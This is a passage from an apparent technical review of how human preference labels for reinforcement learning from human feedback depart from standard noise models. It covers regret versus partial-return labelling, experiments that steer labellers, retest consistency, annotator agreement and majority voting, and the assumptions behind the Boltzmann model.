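To test whether a better fit led to better behaviour, Knox and colleagues divided the labels into equal parts, used each model to fit a reward function to every part, and scored the resulting policies on the true reward. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average return was almost always slightly higher. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. Its advantage in returns was statistically significant at 36 and 90 labels but not at 18.

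Partial return produced good policies only after a second round of data collection. In the first round, the two segments in each pair always had the same number of moves before any episode ended. The policies learned from those labels with partial return were all worse than random behaviour, while those learned with regret were all near-optimal. Knox and colleagues then collected a second round, about a fifth of the final dataset, solely to improve partial return's results. It included pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other, which determine the constant in the fitted reward. The theory predicts the failure seen with the first round of human labels, and the added comparisons corrected it.

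The learning task was also easy, because the algorithm was given the map features that could affect reward and had to estimate only six weights. In a task this small, a developer with a few hundred suitable labels would have lost little by assuming the wrong statistic.

### Making people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues looked for ways to make people's labels suit a chosen preference model, whereas most research looks for a model that suits people. They tried to change how people turned what they wanted into labels, without changing what they wanted. All four researchers had worked on the 2022 study, and they used its delivery task for most of the experiments. They first posted the results in 2025 and revised them in April 2026.

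Each experiment had a control group and two groups that were each steered towards a different statistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success partly by cross-entropy loss, with the reward scale chosen to fit each dataset best. This loss can't be used to judge a noiseless model, because a single label that contradicts the model makes the loss infinite. They therefore also counted how often the noiseless version of each model predicted the label correctly. The table gives this accuracy beside the cross-entropy result.

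| What changed | Statistic | People (steered / control) | Noiseless accuracy, control | Noiseless accuracy, steered | Cross-entropy against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Lower (p < 0.01) |
| Statistic on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Lower (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Lower (p < 0.01) |
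| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Lower (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Lower (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Slightly lower, not significant |
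| Wording, random transitions | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Wording, random transitions | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Slightly lower, not significant |

The accuracies are more useful than the accompanying significance tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report p = 0.049 for the rise from 60.0% to 86.3%, but a difference that large on nearly 500 labels per group should give a much smaller p-value. However, those labels came from only ten people per group, so any test that treats them as independent overstates the significance.

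### What people do when nobody steers them

The control groups provide the most direct measure of how often noiseless regret predicts a human label. In the control groups of the last three experiments without random transitions, people mostly compared randomly generated segments with a common start. Noiseless regret correctly predicted 69% to 73% of their labels, and noiseless partial return correctly predicted 54% to 60%.

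Both figures were lower in the experiment that showed labellers the statistic. For that experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose pairs the way the 2022 study had, including many on which the two statistics disagreed. The experiment's control data may overlap with the 2022 data. It has 1,793 labels from 50 people (42 in one round and 8 in another), and the 2022 dataset has 1,812 labels, also from 50 people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't say whether they reused any labels, so it would be unwise to count the control group as a separate confirmation.

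Partial return's accuracy of 48.6% may be better than guessing. People could answer "same", and partial return often predicts a tie because many three-step drives have the same partial return. If a prediction counts as correct only when the model and the person agree on left, right or same, random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain how they scored ties, so some of partial return's lower accuracy may come from pairs where it predicts a tie but people prefer one drive.

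Two features of the experiment could also have nudged the first control group towards labelling by regret. While its members practised driving, the screen displayed the "opportunity cost" of each route, which is its regret, and the labelling question was "Which shows better behavior?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they followed the 2022 teaching procedure, so their participants may have seen the same display.

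The later control groups largely address the concern that the display influenced people's labels. These groups saw only the score so far, which is partial return, and were asked the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" If the display had much influence, it should have pushed them towards partial return, but regret still predicted their labels better than partial return did, by 13 to 15 percentage points.

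### Showing the statistic and teaching it

In the first experiment, people in the steered groups saw each segment's partial return or regret while they labelled, but nobody told them to use it. Accuracy rose to about 75% for either statistic. No real project could do this, since displaying the numbers requires the reward function that the project is trying to learn, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. In the remaining quarter of the labels, people departed from the number they were shown, whether because they disagreed with it, ignored it or saw a tie differently.

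The training experiment tested a method that could be used in practice. Participants recruited through Prolific learned to calculate one statistic and practised on 18 pairs of segments, with feedback on 12. The regret group learned a simpler quantity than regret, the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. This ranks segments exactly as regret does when they share a starting state and nothing is random. During labelling, the question referred directly to the statistic, as in "which path has the highest score so far?" Answering that question is closer to doing arithmetic than to stating a preference, yet the answers matched noiseless partial return only 75.5% of the time.

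Afterwards, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Both groups had received the same kind of training, so a wish to please the experimenters can't easily explain the difference. The difference is consistent with the labels from the control groups, but unlike those labels, it doesn't depend on how ties are scored.

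The groups weren't fully comparable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced people who failed the checks, who made up 9 of 19 in both the control and partial return groups but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Without its least careful members, the control group probably labelled better than an ordinary group would, so the experiment may understate the effect of training people in regret.

Training labellers in regret also led to better policies when the learner assumed regret. Training them in partial return didn't improve the policies of a learner that assumed partial return, and the missing comparisons between segments of different lengths seem to be at least part of the cause. Oddly, that learner did better on labels from the people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it had recovered the optimal advantage and used it as a reward, which would be an example, with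 human labels, of the proof described earlier, but they didn't test this.

### Carrying the lesson to a new task

Training labellers on the real task would require knowing its reward function, so the next experiment taught people either partial return or regret on the delivery map and then had them label a different task. In the new task, a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids, and each move reduces the reward by 5 or 15. Training in partial return raised accuracy 26 percentage points above the control group's, but training in regret made no difference.

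Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the regret group's limited improvement to mental effort. The group rated itself worse at working out its statistic (4.6 out of 7, against 6.0 for the partial return group) and found it harder to focus. But its average difficulty in focusing was 2.4 on a scale where 1 means very easy, so trouble with the calculation seems a more likely cause than exhaustion. A person has to plan a route to the goal to work out the best score still available, but needs only three additions to work out the score so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that labels already fitted regret fairly well without training, which left less room to improve. This can only be part of the explanation, because more than a quarter of the labels still contradicted noiseless regret.

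They suggest teaching regret as an intuition next time, since people in the control groups lean towards it without calculating anything.

Regret predicted the regret group's labels no better than the control group's, but the regret group's labels produced near-optimal policies more often. With ten people per group, the difference may be due to chance.

### Rewording the question

The easiest intervention is to change the question labellers are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wordings by voting among themselves. They used "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret.

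The first wording raised noiseless partial return's accuracy by about ten points. The second had no clear effect, perhaps because people asked which path they prefer are already judging the decisions. Most developers fit a partial return model, so a ten-point gain from just rewording the question is attractive to them. However, the first wording didn't make people label by partial return alone. In the plotted data, a segment's effect on the van's position still seemed to influence their answers.

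This experiment had only nine people per group. The researchers had removed 33 of the 60 participants and couldn't find a tenth person for the regret question who passed the checks. They stopped looking because the pool of participants might have changed by the time they found one.

### Luck and good decisions

None of the tasks so far involves chance, so a labeller who judges decisions (regret) and one who judges outcomes (the change in expected return) would give identical labels. To distinguish the two, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, so entering is worth the risk only when the van is far from the destination.

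In an invented example, a van is in a position worth 48 if it drives on normally. Entering a tunnel is worth 40 on average, but the van happens to come out beside the destination, in a position worth 49. Driving on scores 0 for both change in expected return and regret. Taking the tunnel has a change in expected return of +1, which is better, but a regret of 48 − 40 = 8, which is worse. A person who judges outcomes should therefore prefer the tunnel, and one who judges decisions should prefer driving on.

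The result doesn't settle which of the two models better describes how people label. In the control group, the noiseless versions of the models correctly predicted 67.8% and 65.9% of the labels, a difference too small to be conclusive with ten people. Overall accuracy also understates any difference between the models, because the two statistics can differ only for segments in which a van enters a tunnel. Accuracy on pairs that include such a segment would be a better test, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report it.

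Rewording the question didn't help much here either. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" lowered noiseless regret's accuracy from 65.9% to 61.2%, although the cross-entropy improved slightly. One measure can improve while the other worsens because accuracy counts every label equally, whereas cross-entropy depends heavily on pairs with large gaps. The other wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to favour the change in expected return but moved labels significantly towards regret. People may have read the question as a choice between plans, but nobody predicted this result and it was one of several tests, so it deserves little weight.

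The regret theorem doesn't apply to labels that reward luck, so it matters whether people give such labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think both partial return labels and regret labels could be useful. The first can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. They propose collecting separate datasets under different instructions and learning from them together.

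### A borrowed goal on a small map

The researchers gave every participant a goal and paid them a fixed sum, so participants had no financial stake in the van's profits. The labels therefore show how people compare behaviour when the goal is clear and measured in dollars. People who judge by their own taste may not have anything like a reward function that assigns a number to each step. Knox and colleagues describe teaching the goal and then hiding it from the algorithm as a common design, and it is hard to see how else they could have tested a statistic against the labels. But this design makes their evidence weakest for goals that nobody can write down, which is where RLHF is most useful.

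Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions did more than teach people the rules of the task more thoroughly. They point out that everyone had to pass a test on the rules. Also, if one group had only understood the rewards better, its preferences should have fitted both models better than the other groups' preferences did, and in the experiments on the original map no group's did. The argument is convincing for the two experiments with large effects.

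Knox and colleagues deliberately made optimal behaviour hard to recognise by using a map on which bad driving is obvious but the best route from most positions isn't. Regret still predicted people's preferences better than partial return did. However, the map was small, and people could see all of it. Knox and colleagues name chess and Go as tasks where the two statistics differ, because the reward stays constant until the game ends and partial return doesn't distinguish one stretch of play from another. Most people can't tell a good move from a slightly bad one in these games, so labellers may be least able to judge regret in the tasks where it has the greatest advantage over partial return.

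The main gap in the evidence on noise is that neither study separates labellers' random mistakes from errors caused by modelling the wrong statistic. Noiseless regret fails on 30% of labels, some of which may be random mistakes and others careful answers based on a different standard. Letting the weights on start, reward and finish vary lowered the loss only from 0.573 to 0.548 in the 2022 data, so reweighting them explains little of the remaining error. Asking the same person about the same pair twice would measure random mistakes directly. Data close to this may already exist, because the control groups in the training and wording experiments used the same interface and apparently labelled the same 500 pairs. The rate at which those groups disagree would limit how well any model could predict their labels.

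## Noise observed in collected human labels

If one person judges the same pair twice, and each answer independently matches their underlying preference with probability p, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table compares Boltzmann noise with β = 1, constant-flip noise that reverses 10% of labels, and a bias that pushes everyone towards the wrong option.

| Noise | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Majority of many answers |
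|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 73% right, 61% agree | 95% right, 91% agree | Right |
| Constant-flip | 90% right, 82% agree | 90% right, 82% agree | Right |
| Systematic bias | 0% right, 100% agree | 0% right, 100% agree | Wrong |

Under Boltzmann noise, labeling errors become steadily rarer as the gap in value between two responses grows. Under constant-flip noise, the error rate stays the same whatever the gap. Under a systematic bias, collecting more labels only makes a wrong majority more certain. Researchers can't observe the gap in real data, so they use substitutes, such as how strongly annotators say they prefer one response.

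### One person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own preference labels. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions, and one response in each pair drew on personal information they had supplied. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%.

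If errors were independent and equally common on both days, each answer was right 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is a rough estimate because a second answer of "about the same" didn't count as agreement, so some of the other 32% may be ties, and some people may really have changed their minds.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Implied accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|
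| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |

People were more consistent when their first preference was strong, which fits Boltzmann noise better than constant-flip noise. But with groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, even before accounting for all the answers coming from only ten people.

The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, and it predicted 72.8% of those labels, close to the 73.9% retest rate. A model can exceed the retest rate, which compares two noisy answers with each other. One that knew everyone's underlying preference would match about 85% of single answers. If the noise is Boltzmann, dropping the weak preferences also removes the near ties, which carry the most information about the size of the gap between two options.

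### Several people, one pair

Most datasets report agreement between different people, which mixes error with differences in taste. If half of people always prefer A and half always prefer B, two randomly chosen people agree half the time, just as they would if everyone answered by coin toss. Asking each person the same question twice would separate the two cases.

*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, above the 60–75% range it cites. The memory study found a lower figure for people repeating their own answers, probably because it used harder pairs or different people. On the same pairs, two people shouldn't on average agree with each other more often than each agrees with their own earlier answers. Language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another on more than 90% of the pairs.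 Models with similar training may share a bias, which would also raise agreement, but *TaP* treats their labels as reliably reflecting human preferences.

Filtering can produce much higher agreement figures. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for the 40,476 comparisons of chatbot responses in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, each labelled by three to five annotators. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements most. But for each comparison the researchers kept only the three annotations that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart.

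Suppose five annotators rate a pair on the dataset's scale, where −3 means the first response is much better and 3 means the second is. Their ratings are −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3, which looks like near-perfect agreement, although two of the five preferred the other response. With five people and two directions, at least three always choose the same side, even if everyone answers at random. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the high reliability to the filtering. The kappa measures agreement in the released data and gives little information about how often a single annotator errs.

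Averages can also be much more stable than single labels. If 60% of people prefer A, a sample of 400 labels estimates that share with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, even if each label is hard to predict. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the responses marked the advertising as such and 0.966 when they didn't. This test can't detect a bias common to all annotators, because that bias would appear in both halves.

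Data on many people judging the same prompt are still scarce. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can use it to check whether a near tie comes from two groups with firm, opposite views, if the same people answered enough other questions to reveal which group they belong to. The median annotator completed 26 conversations.

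### Whether errors shrink as the gap grows

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited the HelpSteer3 labels by withholding one annotator and checking whether the others predicted that person's choice, using only cases in which all the others preferred the same response. The withheld annotator agreed more often when the others' preferences were stronger. When the audit instead reused the annotations that had produced the final label, agreement was 100% at every strength except a tie, but this check is circular and reveals little.

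This result is evidence against pure constant-flip noise, but it is also consistent with many other curves that slope in the same direction. The audit also can't distinguish a pair with a large gap from a pair that people judge with less noise. The same problem appears mathematically in Xing's theorem about varying attention.

The substitutes for the gap are also imperfect. In *ResponseRank* (2025), training on annotators' stated preference strength worked less well than training on how many annotators agreed. Response time could also indicate the gap if close comparisons take longer, but its correlation with agreement was only −0.05. Testing for a logistic curve would require a measure of the gap that doesn't come from the labels, and neither stated strength nor agreement provides one.

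### When most labels contradict the reward

Simulated robotics tasks come with a reward function, so researchers can compare human labels with it directly, but their experiments usually add artificial errors to labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts its noise from *B-Pref*, including random reversals and missing labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reverses 10%, 20% or 40% of labels and describes these rates as realistic.

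In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human preference labels with the task's reward in two datasets of a simulated robotic hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

Random error alone doesn't produce an expected rate of contradiction with the reward above 50%. A labeller who tosses a coin for every pair contradicts the reward half the time, and both Boltzmann noise with a positive β and constant-flip noise below 50% produce fewer contradictions. A small sample can exceed 50% by luck. With 100 coin-flip labels, 60 or more would contradict the reward about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. If luck doesn't explain a rate above 50%, the simplest explanation is that people judged the clips by a standard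 other than the reward.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly reversing a growing share of labels in tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Every preference-based method performed worse as the share approached 50%, and their own method's lead shrank. They conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method in the pen tasks.

The injected errors reproduce the percentage of labels in the pen data that contradict the reward, but not necessarily the cause. Randomly reversing 50% of the labels destroys all the information in them. Labels that follow a different standard may contradict the reward just as often and still contain plenty of information about that standard.

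The pen-task scores don't show whether most of the labels were wrong. The method of Yang and colleagues scored 70.2 on the first dataset and 89.0 on the second, which seems far too high for training on mostly wrong labels. But agents trained on recorded data sometimes do well even with a wrong reward, because the training keeps them close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues chose their main benchmark partly to avoid this problem.

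An invented example shows how the wrong segment statistic can make consistent labels look like noise. Suppose the reward at each step is a number from 0 to 10 that measures how closely the pen matches its target position. In clip A the hand is losing its grip, and the rewards are 8, 6 and 4. In clip B it is recovering, and the rewards are 2, 4 and 6. The rewards sum to 18 for A and 12 for B, so partial return favours A. A labeller who judges how well the hand is handling the pen would prefer B every time.

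Suppose three of every five pairs are like this one and both standards agree on the other two. Then 60% of the labels contradict partial return, although the labeller has made no mistakes. If the gap in partial return is 6 in every pair, the value of β that best fits these labels is log(0.4/0.6)/6, or about −0.07, which describes someone who tends to choose the clip with the lower partial return. If a developer requires β to be at least zero, the best value is zero, and the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen even though the labels are perfectly consistent.

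Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't reduce the contradiction rate, but asking people about the same clips twice would help identify the cause, as it would for the delivery-task labels.

A contradiction rate is easier to interpret when labellers know what the reward measures. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* compares learned rewards with a simulator's reward on the grounds that the labellers' instructions closely matched the simulator's reward. In the hopping robot task, for example, both the instructions and the reward favoured speed and stability.

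People's beliefs about the agent can also change the standard they use. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which influencing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. A developer who pooled labels from people with different beliefs might mistake the resulting disagreement for carelessness.

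### Answers without a settled opinion

All these patterns assume that the labeller has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often doubtful, especially for questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated political questions months later. Such people may have no opinion and answer only to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

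Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same annotator rated identical or similar material more than once. They used two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM for chatbot responses and PluriHarms for how harmful a request is. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs of ratings | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|
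| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two PRISM figures are very different. Annotators at or above the median inconsistency rate can account for at most about a third of the 683 pairs, because a larger share would produce more than 136 inconsistencies. Their individual rates are therefore based on few ratings each, which makes it less certain that a typical annotator is inconsistent more than half the time.

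One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to a reworded version. When Ghafouri and colleagues judged two requests equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this covers only three pairs of requests.

These percentages aren't error rates for preference labels. Someone who rates two responses 70 and 60 one day and 50 and 40 the next has lowered both ratings by 20 points but still prefers the first response. Comparing two responses side by side removes this kind of drift, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

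In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Zero-mean noise around a shared opinion wouldn't produce this pattern.

Part of the pattern may come from the scale. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency favours people who see harm in almost everything. Removing the less consistent raters would then discard more permissive judgments along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on the data.

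Working conditions could produce another directional error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that pressure during annotation may cause long-lasting changes in what raters reward, and it proposes an audit to test this. The hypothesis is plausible, but the effect has not yet been measured.

### Flips that depend on the example

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the Boltzmann model for people's intentions and add a second stage that may reverse the label. If the Boltzmann probability of a label is p and the chance of a reversal is ε, the probability of observing that label is

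(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Constant-flip noise uses a single flip probability ε for the whole dataset. Here, ε is a logistic function of the example's features: the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to a language model, and the rewards that the model being trained assigns to them. A label with probability p = 0.9 before flipping has probability 0.86 if ε is 0.05 and 0.66 if ε is 0.3. When ε is above 0.5, the response that most people would prefer can become the less likely one to be labeled as preferred, which never happens with ordinary Boltzmann noise.

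It is hard to tell a likely reversal from a close call. A label probability of 0.66 could mean p = 0.9 with ε = 0.3, or p = 0.66 with no reversals. Xu and colleagues separate the two cases using the features and the order in which networks learn. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the researchers first train the language model for a while and then use it to estimate ε.

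The corrected loss gives less weight to labels that the model assigns a low probability. At ε = 0.3, a label assigned a 90% probability keeps 55% of its usual weight in training, while one assigned 10% keeps 12%. This helps if the unlikely label is a mistake, but if the model is wrong, it reduces the weight of the labels that could correct it.

Xu and colleagues include length because longer responses take more effort and may cause more mistakes. This is reasonable but may not hold for every group of annotators. *ResponseRank* suggests that people may skim long texts, in which case longer responses might not take more time to judge.

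### A lower β for biased labels

A well-known puzzle describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Collecting more answers wouldn't correct this error, since most people make it.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, respond by giving each label its own β. A language model reads the question and the response the person chose, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets

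β = logistic( k(θ − D) )

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.02. Because D depends on the response chosen, someone who answers the Linda question correctly keeps a high β even though the question is misleading.

Most of the experiments used three biased labels for every correct one. When training starts with equal rewards, each label pulls on the reward in proportion to its β. For a pair with four labels in that ratio, the biased labels have a combined pull of about 0.05 and the correct label has a pull of 0.98, so the correct answer gets the higher reward. If all four labels had the same β, the biased answer would get the higher reward because its combined pull would be three times as large.

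The gain therefore comes from the bias detector. If every label in a dataset were biased, the method would have little left to learn from.

Horter and colleagues report that models trained this way choose biased responses less often and do no worse on unrelated tasks. They tested the method with simulated labels on questions designed to trigger known biases, so the results don't show how common such biases are in real preference data. They also had to correct the detector where it systematically pointed in the wrong direction, using 20 annotated examples of each bias.

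### Arguments for the Boltzmann form

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for Boltzmann noise before criticising it. One is the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller who knows only the average score of the segments a labeller chooses should assume the most random choice rule that gives that average.

For a pair in which the better segment wins with probability p above ½, a small increase in p lowers the entropy at a rate of log[p/(1 − p)] and raises the average score at a rate equal to the gap. At the optimum, the ratio of these two rates is the same for every pair. Calling this ratio β gives

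log [ p / (1 − p) ] = β × gap

which is the Boltzmann formula. This tells a modeller what to assume when little else is known, and it isn't evidence about how people behave. If the modeller also knew how strongly annotators favour long responses, the same principle would add a term for length.

Random utility models provide another justification. In these models, a person perceives each option's score with a random error and chooses whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. Other error distributions give different curves. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives the Boltzmann formula from a more general model of uncertain rewards, but only under specific assumptions about how those rewards are distributed.

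Normal errors with the same spread give a wrong answer 29% of the time at a gap of 1, compared with 27% for the logistic curve. At a gap of 10, the rates are about 1 in 57 million for normal errors and 1 in 22,000 for the logistic curve. Ordinary datasets are far too small to show this difference, but partial return labels identify the right action in the gambling task only through mistakes this rare.

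The formula is probably popular largely because it is convenient. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss has a single lowest point, apart from reward changes that would not affect the labels. The exponential also lets DPO and contrastive preference learning train a policy without a separate reward model. A more realistic model of labeling error may lose both advantages.

### Groups and menus

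The Boltzmann model cannot represent some disagreements between annotators. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, and none of them makes mistakes. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, and the best Boltzmann fit gives all three responses the same reward, as if every annotator were indifferent.

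*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a separate multiplier, which is 0 for someone who answers at random and 1 for the standard Boltzmann model. The multiplier can represent differences in care but not opposite tastes. Modelling groups with different rewards is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise labels alone can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that annotators would have to rank at least three responses at a time to make this possible.

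The Boltzmann model has another weakness when annotators rank more than two responses, because it assumes Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer and a long one, and a developer adds a second long answer that differs from the first by one word. The model then predicts that each answer will be chosen a third of the time. But people who want a short answer would presumably still choose it, leaving the long answers with a quarter each. The same problem arises when annotators pick the best of several responses, but it isn't visible in pairwise labels because each comparison has only two options.

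## When labels can be treated as noiseless

Human preference labels are generally noisy because people often disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Treating them as noiseless can still be reasonable if errors are rare in a particular dataset or wouldn't change the conclusion.

### Large gaps

Under Boltzmann noise, a label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(β × gap)). The table uses β = 1.

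| Gap | Share of labels that are wrong | Chance that 100 labels are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | Practically zero |
| 1 | 26.9% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 11.9% | 3 in a million |
| 4 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 97% |

The required gap depends on the number of labels and on how the learner uses them. A learner that discards every reward function contradicted by a label needs every label to be correct. The chance of at least one error among n labels is at most n × exp(−β × gap). This bound is below 5% when β × gap exceeds log(20n), which is 7.6 for 100 labels and 12.2 for 10,000.

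Near ties cause most of the errors. If gaps were spread evenly from 0 to 8, the error rate would be 8.7%, and pairs with a gap below 1 would make up an eighth of the data but produce 55% of the errors. Dropping all pairs with a gap below 2 would reduce the error rate to 2.1%, but the developer would have to know the gaps to do this. In the scaling-law test by Aouad and colleagues, where one model had written both responses in each pair, Boltzmann noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, the same rate as if every pair had a gap of 0.68.

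Label errors on near ties do little harm if the aim is to choose between two responses. At β = 1, trusting a single label loses gap/(1 + exp(gap)) on average, which is never more than 0.28. The errors are more serious if the learner needs those pairs to estimate a reward, as the cleaning robot did when it looked for the penalty for a broken cup.

Large gaps don't prevent errors that are unrelated to the gap. In the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, many people who had passed the test still preferred hitting a sheep at least once, although the gap was very large. A gap can also be large in one statistic and small in the other. In the gambling task with a prize of 11, "safe" and "win" are far apart in partial return, but a Boltzmann regret labeller gets the pair wrong 38% of the time.

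### Repeated labels

A developer can reduce random error by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority. Let q be the chance that one label is wrong, and suppose that n people answer independently, with n odd. With three labels, the majority is wrong if all three are wrong, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). In general,

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

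where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are wrong. With β = 1:

| Labels per pair | Majority wrong, gap of 0.5 | Majority wrong, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 27.9% | 12.4% |
| 11 | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| 51 | 3.7% | 0.02% |

If n annotators label a pair independently and each is wrong with probability q < ½, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the majority label is wrong to at most exp(−2n(½ − q)²). In the Boltzmann model with inverse temperature β, ½ − q is about β × gap/4 when the gap between the two responses' scores is small, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to keep the same bound. The three to five annotators per pair in a dataset such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* are far too few to make near ties noiseless.

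The calculation also requires the answers to be independent. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study a version of Boltzmann noise for rankings of several items. Under that model, a single ranking of a list containing many copies of A and B provides many independent comparisons of the two. They doubt that a real person would rank this way. Someone who answers the same question twice in an hour probably remembers the first answer, so those answers may not be independent either.

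Voting can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a long, impressive answer that misleads everybody, and labels on the other pairs are wrong 27% of the time. With 51 labels per pair, the majority is right on almost all the other pairs and wrong on every misleading one. About a tenth of the final labels are then wrong, and adding voters won't correct them. The misleading pairs also have unanimous votes, so a filter that keeps pairs with high agreement would keep all of them. The bounds in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* behave similarly, because extra sources reduce the term for random noise but not the term for bias.

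If the voters want different things, the majority labels may not match any reward function. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Replacing the individual labels with the majority label turns each 67% into 100%, so the labels look noiseless but still form a cycle. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a *von Neumann winner* instead of a reward function. This is a policy, possibly a randomized one, that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, it chooses each response a third of the time.

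Even without a cycle, a vote doesn't measure how much people care. If three people each gain 1 from choosing A over B and two each lose 5, the majority prefers A although B gives the higher total.

### Automatic labellers

An automatic labeller can give the same answer every time, which removes random noise but doesn't make the answer correct.

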